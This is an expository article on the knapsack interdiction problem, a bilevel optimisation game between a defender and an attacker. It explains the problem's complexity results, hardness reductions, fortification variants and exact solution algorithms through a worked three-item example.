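# Knapsack interdiction as a model of attack and defence, with whole and partial protection

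## What is the knapsack interdiction problem, and how does it model attack and defence?

Knapsack interdiction is an optimisation problem with two players and a common set of items. A defender moves first and spends a limited budget on removing some of the items. An attacker then sees what is left and takes the most valuable collection that fits within a limited capacity. The defender wants that collection to be worth as little as possible. The problem belongs to bilevel optimisation, a branch of operational research that deals with problems where one of the constraints is that another player will respond optimally. Researchers use it as a simple model of protecting targets against a capable opponent. They also use it to test algorithms, because it can be written down in three lines but is very hard to solve.

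### The attacker's problem on its own

Without the defender, the attacker faces the 0-1 knapsack problem. Each item i has a profit p and a weight w, and the knapsack has a capacity C. For each item, the attacker sets a variable y to 1 to take it or 0 to leave it. The attacker tries to maximise the total profit p·y while keeping the total weight w·y within C. The dot means multiplying the two values for each item and adding the results.

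*Bilevel Knapsack with interdiction constraints* (Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example with three items, which have profits (4, 3, 3) and weights (4, 3, 2), and a capacity of 4. No two items fit together, since even the lightest pair, items 2 and 3, weighs 5. So the attacker takes only item 1, which has the highest profit, 4.

The attacker's problem is much easier if the attacker may take part of an item for a proportional part of its profit and weight. George Dantzig gave a greedy rule for this fractional version in 1957. The attacker sorts the items by profit per unit of weight, from highest to lowest, and takes them whole in that order until one no longer fits, then takes just enough of that item to fill the remaining space. At most one item is split, and the literature calls it the split item or critical item. The rule is optimal because moving capacity from an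 item to a better one that is still available never reduces the profit.

The ratios of the three items are 1, 1 and 3/2. The fractional attacker takes item 3 first, using 2 units of capacity for a profit of 3. It fills the other 2 units with half of item 1 or two thirds of item 2, either of which adds a profit of 2. Its total profit is 5, compared with 4 for the 0-1 attacker.

The fractional value is at least the 0-1 value, because the fractional attacker can take any load the 0-1 attacker can. It is at most twice the 0-1 value if each item fits into the knapsack by itself. The fractional load consists of items taken whole and a fragment of one split item. A 0-1 attacker could take either the whole items or all of the split item, and the better of these is worth at least half the fractional total. In the example, the whole items are worth 3, the split item is worth 4, and the fractional total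 is 5.

### Adding the defender

Now give each item a removal cost c and give the defender a budget B. The defender's variable x is 1 for an item that the defender removes and 0 for an item that stays. Weninger (2026), in *A simple (2 + ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction*, states the problem in two layers. The inner one is the attacker's best response to a given removal:

K(x) = max { p·y : y ∈ {0,1}ⁿ, w·y ≤ C, y ≤ 1 − x }

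The outer one is the defender's choice:

minimise K(x) over all x ∈ {0,1}ⁿ with c·x ≤ B.

All the interaction between the players sits in the constraint y ≤ 1 − x, which applies to each item separately. If x is 1 for an item, then y can be at most 0 and the attacker cannot have it. If x is 0, the constraint only says that y is at most 1, which was true anyway. One could just as well leave a removed item on the table and set its profit to zero, and K(x) would come out the same. (The two descriptions come apart once protection can be partial.)

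Two conditions keep the problem from being trivial. Removing every item must cost more than B, or the defender could remove them all and leave the attacker nothing. The items must also weigh more than C in total, or the attacker could take everything the defender leaves.

In the three-item instance the removal costs are (2, 1, 1) and the budget is 2. Of the eight possible sets of items, three are too expensive, namely those that combine item 1 with anything else. The defender has five options:

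| Items removed | Cost | Attacker's best load | K(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | item 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | item 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | item 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | item 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | item 2 or item 3 | 3 |

The value of the game is 3, and the only way to reach it is to remove item 1.

Removing another item never helps the attacker, so the defender can keep removing items until the budget allows no more. That leaves two serious candidates, removing item 1 alone or removing items 2 and 3 together, each of which uses the whole budget. The better choice is the one that most reduces the profit of the attacker's best remaining load, which depends on how the items fit together in the knapsack. The total profit removed can therefore be misleading. Removing items 2 and 3 eliminates 6 units of profit, compared with 4 for item 1, but the attacker could never have taken all 6 units because the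 two items don't fit in the knapsack together.

Some units of the defender's budget also reduce the attacker's gain more than others. If the budget is 0 or 1, the attacker gets 4. If it is 2 or 3, the attacker gets 3, since removing item 1 and one of the others still leaves an item worth 3. A budget of 4 lets the defender remove everything, which cuts the attacker's gain from 3 to 0.

### Who moves first, and why ties do not matter

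A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is one in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Here the defender leads and the attacker follows. Reversing the order would change the result. If the attacker had to announce a load first and the defender could then remove items from it, the attacker would get nothing instead of 3, because every load that fits is a single item and the defender can remove any single item.

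Bilevel problems are usually ambiguous, because the follower may have several equally good responses and the leader may care which one the follower picks. An "optimistic" formulation assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a "pessimistic" one assumes the reverse; the two can have different solutions. Knapsack interdiction avoids this ambiguity, as Caprara and colleagues point out, because both players measure the outcome by the same number. After item 1 is removed, the attacker and the defender are both indifferent between item 2 and item 3, since the loss is 3 either way.

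This depends on the attacker and defender having exactly opposed interests. If the defender valued item 2 at 1 and item 3 at 10, while the attacker still valued each at 3, the attacker's arbitrary choice between them would determine how well the defence worked, and the model would need a rule for that choice.

### From marketing to ports

The problem first appeared in DeNegre's 2011 doctoral thesis as a test case for a new solver for bilevel integer programs, illustrated with a marketing example. Company B is planning next year's campaigns on a fixed budget, and each region or demographic group it could target has a cost and an expected benefit. Company A is larger and dominates the market, and B cannot establish a worthwhile campaign in any region that A also targets. A can therefore use its own budget to choose which regions to close to B. The regions are the items, A is the leader and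 B is the follower. Neither company is defending anything in the ordinary sense, and Caprara and colleagues call the leader "hostile".

The same mathematics can also model defence. In *Approximation Algorithms for Interdiction Problem with Packing Constraints*, Chen, Wu and Zhang (2022) treat the follower as an attacker who profits from hitting items, and the leader as a defender who protects a subset of them to keep that profit down. "Removing" an item means protecting it so well that attacking it is pointless. They present this as an abstract model of defence problems in general, motivated by research on protecting ports, airports and other infrastructure.

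The name "bilevel knapsack" also covers several other problems. In one, the leader sets the capacity of the follower's knapsack. In another, the leader changes the profits of items and wants the combined profit of both players to be high, so their interests largely align. In a third, the leader sets the weights of some items and earns a payoff when the follower picks them. Papers on the interdiction version usually use its full title, the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints. Caprara and colleagues explain why the difference matters for computation. When the leader controls only the capacity, one table of the follower's best load at each capacity covers every situation. When the leader removes items, each choice of removals leaves a different set of items, and the number of possible sets doubles with every item added to the problem.

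### What the model assumes

Della Croce and Scatamacchia (2018), in *A new exact approach for the Bilevel Knapsack with Interdiction Constraints*, name two standard assumptions of Stackelberg games: each player knows the problem the other is solving, and each pursues only their own objective. For attack and defence, these two assumptions and those built into the formulas are as follows.

- The attacker sees exactly which items the defender removed. This is expensive for the defender. Suppose the defender could draw the removal at random and hide the result, removing item 1 with probability 4/7 and items 2 and 3 together with probability 3/7. Each item would then offer the attacker an expected profit of 12/7, well below 3. Security games build on this kind of randomisation.
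- The defender knows the attacker's profits, weights and capacity. In practice this is probably the hardest information to get, and small errors can matter: with a capacity of 5 instead of 4, items 2 and 3 fit together, and removing item 1 leaves the attacker 6.
- The attacker finds the best load. If the attacker is less able than that, K(x) is still a valid upper limit on the damage, though the removal that minimises it need not be the best one against a clumsy opponent. An attacker who packed whole items in order of their ratio would start with item 3, find no room for anything else, and stop at 3 with no defence in place.
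- Removal works perfectly. A removed item yields nothing, however hard the attacker tries, and an item that stays has no protection at all.
- Values add up. The model has no room for a generator and its backup, where losing either one is a nuisance and losing both is a disaster.
- Each player has one budget. An attacker short of both people and time would need two capacity constraints. Chen and colleagues treat this more general problem, with knapsack interdiction as the special case of one constraint on each side.
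- The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, and the defender puts no value on unspent budget. A stolen laptop shows how this can fail: the thief cares about the resale price and the owner about the files.

A defender may well want to plan for an attacker who plays perfectly, since that assumption is cautious. Assuming perfect removal is optimistic, because it overstates what the defender's money buys.

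### The vocabulary of difficulty

Research on this problem uses four ideas from complexity theory. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, give the standard definitions, with the ordinary knapsack problem as one of their examples. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The theory deals with yes-no questions, so we restate an optimisation problem as one by fixing a target t. For the knapsack problem, the question is whether there is a load worth at least t.

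NP is the class of yes-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The knapsack question is in NP because the load is the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up its weight and profit. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The knapsack question is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

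The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ2p, contains questions of the more demanding form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" The defender's question has this form: is there a removal within the defender's budget such that every load the attacker can still carry is worth at most t? For the three items and t = 3, the answer is yes, with item 1 as the removal. But the removal alone no longer works as a quick proof, because checking it means making sure that no remaining load is worth more than t, which is itself a knapsack problem. Researchers widely believe that Σ2p is strictly larger than NP, and knapsack interdiction is Σ2p-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in the class.

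The ordinary knapsack problem can be solved in pseudopolynomial time, a weaker standard of efficiency than polynomial time. The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each capacity from 0 to C. Each cell holds the best profit from the items so far within that capacity. If the new item is left out, the profit is the value in the cell above. If it is put in, the profit is the item's own profit plus the value one row up and w columns to the left, where w is the item's weight. The cell takes the larger of the two. For n items the table has about n·C cells, which is fine when C is a few thousand. But a thirty-digit capacity takes only one line to write down and needs at least 10²⁹ columns, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers and exponential in their length. Problems like knapsack, which are hard only when the numbers are huge, are called weakly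 NP-hard. A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small, and it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

Approximation schemes give up a little solution quality for speed. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) gets within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum, for any ε > 0, in time that is polynomial once ε is fixed but may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. In a fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS), the time is polynomial in 1/ε as well. The ordinary knapsack problem has an FPTAS. It rounds every profit down to a multiple of ε/n times the largest profit, where n is the number of items, then solves the rounded problem exactly with a table indexed by profit. Each item loses at most one rounding step, so n items lose at most ε times the largest profit. This is at most a fraction ε of the optimum, because the most profitable item fits in the knapsack by itself.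 When all profits are integers, choosing ε smaller than one over their sum brings the error below 1, so the FPTAS gives an exact answer in pseudopolynomial time. It follows that a strongly NP-hard problem with integer values of moderate size has no FPTAS unless P = NP.

An approximation algorithm for the defender returns a removal x and guarantees that the attacker's best response to x is worth at most a stated factor times the lowest value that any removal within the defender's budget could achieve. Weninger follows the usual convention that the algorithm returns only x, because also finding the attacker's best load would require solving an NP-hard problem exactly. In the three-item instance, removing items 2 and 3 leaves the attacker with a best load worth 4, while the best removal would reduce it to 3. Removing items 2 and 3 is therefore a 4/3-approximation, as is removing nothing.

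## How hard is it to choose what to remove?

Choosing what to remove is almost certainly harder than the knapsack problem it contains. Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) established how much harder in *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*, which extends a 2013 conference paper. They proved that deciding whether a removal within the defender's budget can hold the attacker to at most t is Σ2p-complete. They also proved that this decision remains NP-complete when all the numbers are small, which is more surprising because small numbers make the ordinary knapsack problem easy.

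### Checking a defence

The defender has to solve the attacker's knapsack problem exactly to check even one proposed removal. The table method does this quickly when the capacity is modest, but a defender who can remove any 20 of 100 items has about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 to choose from.

Operational researchers usually deal with an NP-complete problem by writing it as an integer program and handing it to a commercial solver. An integer program consists of a linear objective and a list of linear constraints, with some or all of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Carvalho (2016), in *Computation of equilibria on integer programming games*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2014 results, writes knapsack interdiction in this form. The defender minimises a number v, subject to the budget and to one constraint for every load that fits in the knapsack. The constraint says that v is at least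 the profit of whatever the defender has left of that load. In the three-item instance only single items fit, so the program is short:

minimise v subject to v ≥ 4(1 − x₁), v ≥ 3(1 − x₂), v ≥ 3(1 − x₃), 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2

Setting x₁ to 1 lowers v to 3, and every other feasible choice leaves it at 4. The difficulty is that each load that fits needs its own constraint, and with n items there can be nearly 2ⁿ such loads.

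Knapsack interdiction almost certainly has no integer programming formulation of polynomial size. A solution to an integer program is a short proof that a computer can check quickly, so any question that reduces to a polynomial-size integer program belongs to NP. If knapsack interdiction reduced to one, so would every other problem in Σ2p, and Σ2p would equal NP. NP and Σ2p are the first and second levels of the polynomial hierarchy, an endless sequence of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". If these two levels were equal, all the higher levels would equal NP too, which complexity theorists call a collapse of the hierarchy.

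Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, argue that this matters outside theory because solvers that have done very well on NP-complete problems do much worse on problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Their example, from Gerhard Woeginger, one of the four researchers behind the 2014 paper, is an optimisation problem from social choice theory. Two researchers posed it as a challenge to the operational research community in 2016, and it was still open when Grüne and Wulf wrote, although its input is very small. But one unsolved problem is weak evidence, and completeness describes the worst inputs, not typical ones. For knapsack interdiction, Carvalho reports that a method built around a good first guess found an optimal removal quickly in almost all experiments.

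### One proof, step by step

The defender's question is easily seen to belong to Σ2p because it already has the form "is there a removal such that, for every load, ...". Showing that nothing in Σ2p is harder takes more work. The standard method is a reduction, which translates each instance of a problem already known to be Σ2p-complete into an instance of knapsack interdiction with the same answer. A fast algorithm for knapsack interdiction would then give a fast algorithm for the other problem too.

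Carvalho gives the reduction in full, starting from Subset-Sum-Interval, which Eggermont and Woeginger had proved Σ2p-complete. The input is a list of k positive whole numbers, a starting point R and a number r that is at most k. The question is whether there is a number S among the 2ʳ consecutive whole numbers beginning at R such that, for every selection from the list, the sum differs from S.

For the list 1, 2, 5 with R = 3 and r = 2, the candidates are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three of these are sums of numbers in the list, since 3 = 1 + 2, 5 is in the list, and 6 = 1 + 5. No numbers in the list add up to 4, so the answer is yes.

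The translation builds a knapsack interdiction instance from three kinds of item, all with profit equal to weight. Q is the sum of the whole list, which is 8 here.

| Kind of item | How many | Profit and weight | Removal cost | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | one for each number q in the list | q | r + 1 | 1, 2, 5, at cost 3 each |
| Padding | r, numbered j = 0 to r − 1 | Q + 2ʲ | 1 | 9, 10, at cost 1 each |
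| Dummy | r | Q | 1 | 8, 8, at cost 1 each |

The defender's budget is r, and the attacker's capacity is R + 2ʳ − 1 + rQ. In the example these are 2 and 22. Because profit equals weight, the attacker wants to fill the knapsack as full as possible. The defender must determine whether some removal stops the attacker from filling it completely, which in the example means limiting the attacker to a weight of at most 21.

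The defender cannot afford any ordinary item, since each costs 3 and the budget is 2. What the defender can do is remove two of the four big items, the padding and the dummies. (Removing fewer would only help the attacker.) That leaves two big items, which the attacker takes, and a gap to fill with ordinary items:

| Removed | Big items left | Gap | Best filling of the gap | Attacker's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
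| 8 and 8 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 22 |
| 9 and 8 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 4 | 1 + 2, one short | 21 |
| 10 and 8 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| 9 and 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 6 | 1 + 5 | 22 |

The gap is S, and the defender sets it to 4 by removing the 9 and one of the 8s. This is the only candidate that the attacker can't make out of 1, 2 and 5. So the padding and dummy items encode the "there is" choice, and the ordinary items encode the "for every" choice.

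This works for any r because of the powers of two. Each padding item the defender removes widens the gap by its own power of two, and the rest of the r removals are dummies, which leave the gap unchanged. The removed padding items therefore represent S − R in binary, so the defender can choose among all 2ʳ candidates with only 2r big items. With r = 50, a hundred items give about 10¹⁵ possible gaps.

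The attacker cannot fill the knapsack after leaving out one of the remaining big items, because even the r − 1 largest padding items plus every ordinary item weigh only rQ + 2ʳ − 2, which is R + 1 below the capacity. In the example, that is 10 + 8 = 18 against a capacity of 22. If every candidate is a sum of numbers in the list, the defender cannot stop the attacker from filling the knapsack. At least r big items survive whatever the defender removes. Any r of them weigh between rQ and rQ + 2ʳ − 1, so they leave a gap of between R and R + 2ʳ − 1, and the attacker has a selection that fills it exactly. The defender can therefore hold the attacker below a full knapsack if and only if the answer to the original question is yes, which completes the proof.

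The proof uses only instances in which each item's profit equals its weight, so the defender's problem is Σ2p-complete even when the attacker faces no trade-off between valuable items and light ones.

### When all the numbers are small

The construction needs very large numbers because the padding items grow like powers of two. Knapsack interdiction might therefore be hard only when its numbers are huge, as the ordinary knapsack problem is. Complexity theorists test this by writing the input in unary, so that the number 5 becomes five strokes. The input's length then grows with the size of the numbers, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that length is pseudopolynomial for the original problem. Subset-Sum-Interval becomes easy in unary, so the proof above doesn't show whether knapsack interdiction stays hard.

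The defender's question gets easier in unary, dropping from Σ2p to NP, because a proposed removal serves as a short proof that the table method can check in polynomial time. But Caprara and colleagues showed that the question is still NP-complete. Their reduction starts from vertex cover, a standard NP-complete problem about networks. On a road map, the problem is to decide whether t junctions can be chosen so that every road has at least one end among them.

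They turn each junction and each road into an item, again with profit equal to weight. Junction i gets a small number sᵢ of its own. If Z is the sum of these small numbers, then junction i becomes an item of size Z + sᵢ, and the road between junctions i and j becomes an item of size 5Z − sᵢ − sⱼ. The capacity is 7Z. A road and its own two junctions fill the knapsack exactly, because the small numbers cancel:

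(5Z − sᵢ − sⱼ) + (Z + sᵢ) + (Z + sⱼ) = 7Z

If the map has at least ten junctions, only a road and the two junctions at its ends fill the knapsack exactly. Two roads are too heavy, since they weigh more than 8Z. Junctions alone can't total 7Z, because six weigh less and seven weigh more. One road leaves room for exactly two junctions, whose small numbers must add up to sᵢ + sⱼ. The small numbers form a Sidon sequence, meaning that no two pairs have the same sum, so only the junctions at the ends of that road fit.

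Removing a junction uses 1 unit of the defender's budget of t, and removing a road uses t + 1, so the defender can remove only junctions. The attacker fills the knapsack if both ends of some road remain. The defender prevents this exactly when the removed junctions form a vertex cover, meaning that they include at least one end of every road. Erdős and Turán showed how to build Sidon sequences whose largest member grows only as the square of their length, so all the numbers stay small and the reduction works even when they are written in unary.

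Knapsack interdiction is therefore strongly NP-hard. By the argument in the previous section, it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm and no FPTAS unless P = NP. It does have a PTAS, which is a weaker kind of approximation scheme.

The completeness theorems are unconditional, but their consequences depend on unproved assumptions. Ruling out a pseudopolynomial algorithm or an FPTAS requires assuming P ≠ NP. Ruling out a compact integer program requires assuming NP ≠ Σ2p, which is stronger because the polynomial hierarchy could collapse to NP even if P ≠ NP. Grüne and Wulf (2025) note in *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* that experts think such a collapse unlikely but nobody has ruled it out.

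### Removing items compared with limiting space

Caprara and colleagues studied interdiction alongside two other bilevel knapsack problems. In one, introduced by Dempe and Richter, the leader sets the capacity of the follower's knapsack within given limits. In the other, from Mansi and colleagues, both players pack a common knapsack. The leader first packs items of their own, and the follower then uses the remaining space. Neither problem models attack and defence, because the leader has separate interests and may benefit when the follower takes certain items. All three problems are Σ2p-complete, but otherwise they behave very differently.

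| Problem | What the leader decides | In unary | Approximation in polynomial time, if P ≠ NP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity setting | the size of the follower's knapsack | polynomial | impossible within any constant factor |
| Shared knapsack | which items to pack before the follower | polynomial | impossible within any constant factor |
| Interdiction | which items to remove | NP-complete | PTAS |

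The results in the unary column depend on how much the follower needs to know about the leader's move. When the leader sets a capacity, the follower reacts to a single number, and one table covers every capacity the leader might choose. In the shared knapsack, the leader chooses among exponentially many sets of items, but only the space left over affects the follower's choice. So for each total weight z, the leader finds the most profitable way to use exactly z, works out how the follower would fill the remaining space, and adds up what both choices are worth to the leader. With a capacity of 1,000, there are 1,001 values of z to compare.

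No single number sums up a removal in this way. In the road-map construction, every choice of t junctions uses the same amount of the defender's budget and leaves the attacker with the same capacity, and the items removed have nearly the same total size. Yet one choice may touch every road while another misses one. The attacker's problem depends on exactly which items are gone, which is why interdiction can encode a network.

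The ranking reverses when an approximate solution is enough. In the hardness proofs for capacity setting and the shared knapsack, the follower's items all have whole-number sizes except for one "magic" item of size ½. To the leader, the magic item is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The follower leaves the magic item behind if ordinary items can fill the available space exactly. Otherwise, at least one unit is left over, and the follower adds the magic item. The leader's payoff is therefore 1 if no selection of ordinary items exactly fills the space the leader leaves, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even a hundredth of the best payoff would have to find a payoff of 1 whenever one exists, and so would solve a Σ2p-complete problem.

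In interdiction, the gap between success and failure is much narrower. In the worked example, the question is whether the defender can hold the attacker to 21 instead of 22, a difference of less than 5 per cent, and with longer lists of numbers the relative difference becomes tiny. An approximation algorithm can miss a difference of that size and still meet its guarantee. This is fairly good news for someone defending real targets. The proofs show that it is hard to prevent the last unit of damage, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's profits to within 5 per cent would gain little from preventing it.

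### Equal prices and equal weights

The worked proof relies heavily on the removal costs. Ordinary items cost r + 1 so that the defender can't remove them. Many applied models give every item the same removal cost, so the budget only limits how many items the defender may remove. There is some reason to hope that this makes the problem easier, since the ordinary knapsack problem can be solved in polynomial time when all its weights, or all its profits, are equal.

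Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* that knapsack interdiction is Σ2p-complete even when every removal cost is 1. They start from a logical formula whose true-or-false variables are split into two groups, X and Y, and ask whether some setting of X makes the formula false for every setting of Y. Each variable gets two items, one for each value. The defender gives a variable in X one value by removing the item for the other value, and the attacker sets the variables in Y by packing one item from each pair.

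Price no longer steers the defender towards the right items, so the proof uses profit instead. The items for X carry so much extra profit that if the defender uses a removal on anything else, the attacker can reach the profit target with the X items alone. Further items let the attacker reach the target if the defender removes both items of one variable and neither item of another. The defender therefore has to choose one item to remove for each variable in X, as the proof requires. The attacker then reaches the target exactly when some setting of Y makes the formula true.

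The problem is easier when every item weighs the same to the attacker. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Results on the Bi-Level Interdiction Knapsack Problem with Unit Interdiction Costs*, proved that this case is NP-complete, even with arbitrary removal costs. It falls to NP because the attacker just takes the most profitable items left until the knapsack is full, so anyone can check a proposed removal by sorting. The extra level of difficulty in the general problem comes from the attacker's packing problem and has little to do with removal costs.

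### Many problems, one reason

Caprara and colleagues expected, as a rule of thumb, that the bilevel version of an NP-complete problem would be Σ2p-complete. For a long time, researchers had to write a long, separate proof for each problem. Grüne and Wulf proved much of this rule as a general theorem, building on ideas in Berit Johannes's 2011 doctoral thesis.

Their theorem is about blockers in problems whose solutions are sets of elements, such as loads made up of items or round trips made up of roads. A blocker is a set that contains at least one element of every solution, so removing it leaves no solution. For the knapsack problem, a solution is a load that fits and is worth at least some target, and a blocker is a set of items whose removal keeps the attacker below that target. In the three-item instance, the cheapest blocker of loads worth 4 or more is item 1, at a cost of 2. To block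 loads worth 3 or more, the defender must remove all three items, at a cost of 4. The defender's question is therefore whether a blocker exists within a given budget.

Grüne and Wulf proved that the question is Σ2p-complete for at least 25 classic NP-complete problems, including knapsack, vertex cover, the travelling salesman problem and clique (finding a large group of points in a network that are all linked to each other). The reason is that most proofs of NP-completeness lead back to satisfiability, the question whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Such a proof typically represents "x is true" by one element of the new problem and "x is false" by another, and a solution contains the elements that match a setting that makes the formula true.

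Grüne and Wulf require this match to work in both directions. Every solution of the new problem, restricted to those special elements, must give a solution of the old one, and every solution of the old problem must extend to a solution of the new. Under that condition, removing the element for "x is false" has the same effect as forbidding x to be false in the formula. The two-player version of satisfiability then carries over element by element, so the two-player version of the new problem is at least as hard. Many textbook proofs already satisfy the condition, so extending an old NP-completeness proof to the two-player problem often takes very little new work.

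The 2023 theorem allows each element to have its own removal cost. In 2025, Grüne and Wulf extended it to minimum-cardinality interdiction, in which every removal costs the same and the goal is to remove as few elements as possible. The extension covers about twenty problems, including knapsack, but requires additional conditions. Vertex cover is not on the new list, and it shows why the conditions are needed. If both ends of a single road are forbidden, no choice of junctions can cover that road. Two removals are therefore always enough, and a defender with equal removal costs has hardly anything to decide. Unequal costs can prevent this by making one end of every road too costly to remove.

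Interdiction is easier when the underlying problem is easy. In the interdiction versions of shortest path and maximum flow, one player deletes links from a network and the other then finds the best route or flow. These problems are NP-hard but stay within NP, because finding the best response takes polynomial time. Adding an opponent raises the difficulty by about one level, whether the underlying problem is easy or hard.

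### When some items can be made immune first

Another line of research adds an opening move, in which the player who will later pack the knapsack spends a budget on fortifying some of the items, making them immune to removal. In most of this research, the packer is the defender, such as a power grid operator who wants to keep as much of the grid running as possible, and the remover is the attacker. That swaps the usual roles of attacker and defender, so "packer" and "remover" are clearer names.

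Suppose the packer in the three-item instance may fortify one item, and the remover still has a budget of 2. If the packer fortifies item 1, the remover can take away items 2 and 3, but the packer still gets 4. If the packer fortifies item 2 or 3, the remover takes away item 1 and the packer gets 3, the same as with no fortification. The best item to fortify here is the one the remover would otherwise remove. The choice is harder in larger instances because the remover will look for the best removal among the unfortified items.

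The packer now asks whether there is a fortification such that, for every removal, there is a load worth at least t. Such three-layered questions make up the third level of the hierarchy, Σ3p. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues proved that the three-stage knapsack game is Σ3p-complete, even if every fortification and every removal costs 1. Their proof extends the two-stage one with a third group of variables, which the packer sets by choosing what to fortify. Additional rounds of fortification and removal raise the problem by one level each.

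*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for 26 classic problems, again including knapsack. For each of them, the game with k stages is complete for level k. If the number of stages is part of the input, the game is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains every level of the hierarchy.

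The level depends on more than the number of stages. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues also studied fortification games on networks, in which the last player only has to find a shortest path or a maximum flow. Those games have three stages too, but they are Σ2p-complete, the same level as two-stage knapsack interdiction.

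## How can a good removal be computed?

These hardness results make it very unlikely that one method is fast on every input, but they don't rule out finding the best removal for a particular set of items. Weninger and Fukasawa (2023), in *A fast combinatorial algorithm for the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints*, report that exact methods solved instances with up to 15 items in DeNegre's 2011 thesis, about 50 in 2016, and 500 by 2018. Other researchers have developed polynomial-time methods that find a removal of guaranteed quality, though not necessarily the best one.

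Exact methods need both an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. An upper bound is easy to get by choosing any removal within the budget and solving the attacker's resulting knapsack problem, since the best removal must do at least as well. A lower bound, which proves that no removal can hold the attacker below some value, is much harder to get. General bilevel solvers usually find one by dropping the requirement that the follower respond optimally, so that the leader chooses both x and y. In knapsack interdiction, the defender would then have the attacker take nothing. The bound is therefore 0 on every instance, as Caprara and colleagues point out, and a search that relies on it ends up trying every removal.

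### Adding the attacker's replies one at a time

The integer program in the previous section has one constraint for every load that fits in the knapsack, which is far too many to write down. A cutting-plane method starts with one or two of them and adds others as needed. In each round, the solver finds the removal x and the value v that are best under the current constraints, then solves the attacker's knapsack problem for that x. The value v is a lower bound on the optimal value because the program contains only some of the constraints. The value of the attacker's best load against x is an upper bound. If that load is worth more than v, the method adds its constraint and starts another round. If it is worth exactly v, the two bounds are equal and x is optimal.

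The earlier three-item instance has profits (4, 3, 3), weights (4, 3, 2), removal costs (2, 1, 1), capacity 4 and budget 2. With nothing removed, the attacker takes item 1, so the first constraint is v ≥ 4(1 − x₁). The solver removes item 1 and gets v = 0. The attacker replies with item 2, worth 3, which adds v ≥ 3(1 − x₂). Removing item 1 is still best, now with v = 3. The attacker's reply is also worth 3, so the loop stops without needing the constraint for item 3.

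Caprara and colleagues ran this loop on 40 random instances with 35 to 50 items, and it finished 32 of them within an hour each. One instance with 40 items took 534 rounds and 35 minutes. The loop's weakness is that the lower bound v can rise very slowly. On one 50-item instance whose true value was 764, it had reached only 657 after an hour.

### Pretending that the attacker can split items

Caprara and colleagues' own algorithm begins with a good upper bound, which it gets by replacing the attacker with one who can take fractions of items and finding the best removal against that opponent. The fractional attacker's profit after removal x, written F(x), is never below K(x). Linear programming duality, presented below as an argument about prices, turns the problem of minimising F(x) into a single integer program of ordinary size, which a commercial solver can handle.

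The three-item instance is Caprara and colleagues' own example of how this relaxation can mislead:

| Items removed | Fractional attacker's load | F(x) | K(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | item 3 and half of item 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | item 3 and half of item 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | item 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | item 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | item 3 and two thirds of item 2 | 5 | 3 |

The relaxed problem has value 4, which the defender reaches by removing items 2 and 3, or item 3 alone. But the best removal against a 0-1 attacker is item 1. The relaxation undervalues this removal because items 2 and 3 together exceed the knapsack's capacity by one unit. A fractional attacker loses only one unit of profit as a result, while a 0-1 attacker has to leave out a whole item.

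The algorithm therefore treats the relaxed answer as a first guess. It computes the attacker's true reply, records its value as the best result so far, and solves the relaxed problem again with the added constraint that the removal must reduce the value of that load to below the best result so far. In the example, the first guess is to remove items 2 and 3, and the attacker replies with item 1, worth 4. The new constraint, 4(1 − x₁) ≤ 3, forces the defender to remove item 1, and the attacker's reply is then worth 3. To improve on 3, the defender would have to remove both item 1 and item 2, which requires a budget of 3 when only 2 is available. No removal now satisfies the constraints, so 3 is optimal.

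A further constraint, which Caprara and colleagues call the strong cut, accounts for much of the method's speed on larger instances. A 0-1 attacker can carry everything in the fractional load except the split item, so K(x) is at least F(x) minus that item's profit. If that difference is no lower than the best result so far, x cannot improve on it, and the cut excludes x before the solver examines it. Without the cut, one 35-item instance that had taken 0.7 seconds was still unsolved after an hour.

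The algorithm solved all 40 instances, and its first guess was optimal in 36 of them. It spent most of its running time proving optimality. On the slowest instance, with 50 items, it found the best removal on its second attempt and then solved another 693 integer programs over 25 minutes to confirm that no other removal was better. With 55 items, it solved eight out of ten instances within an hour.

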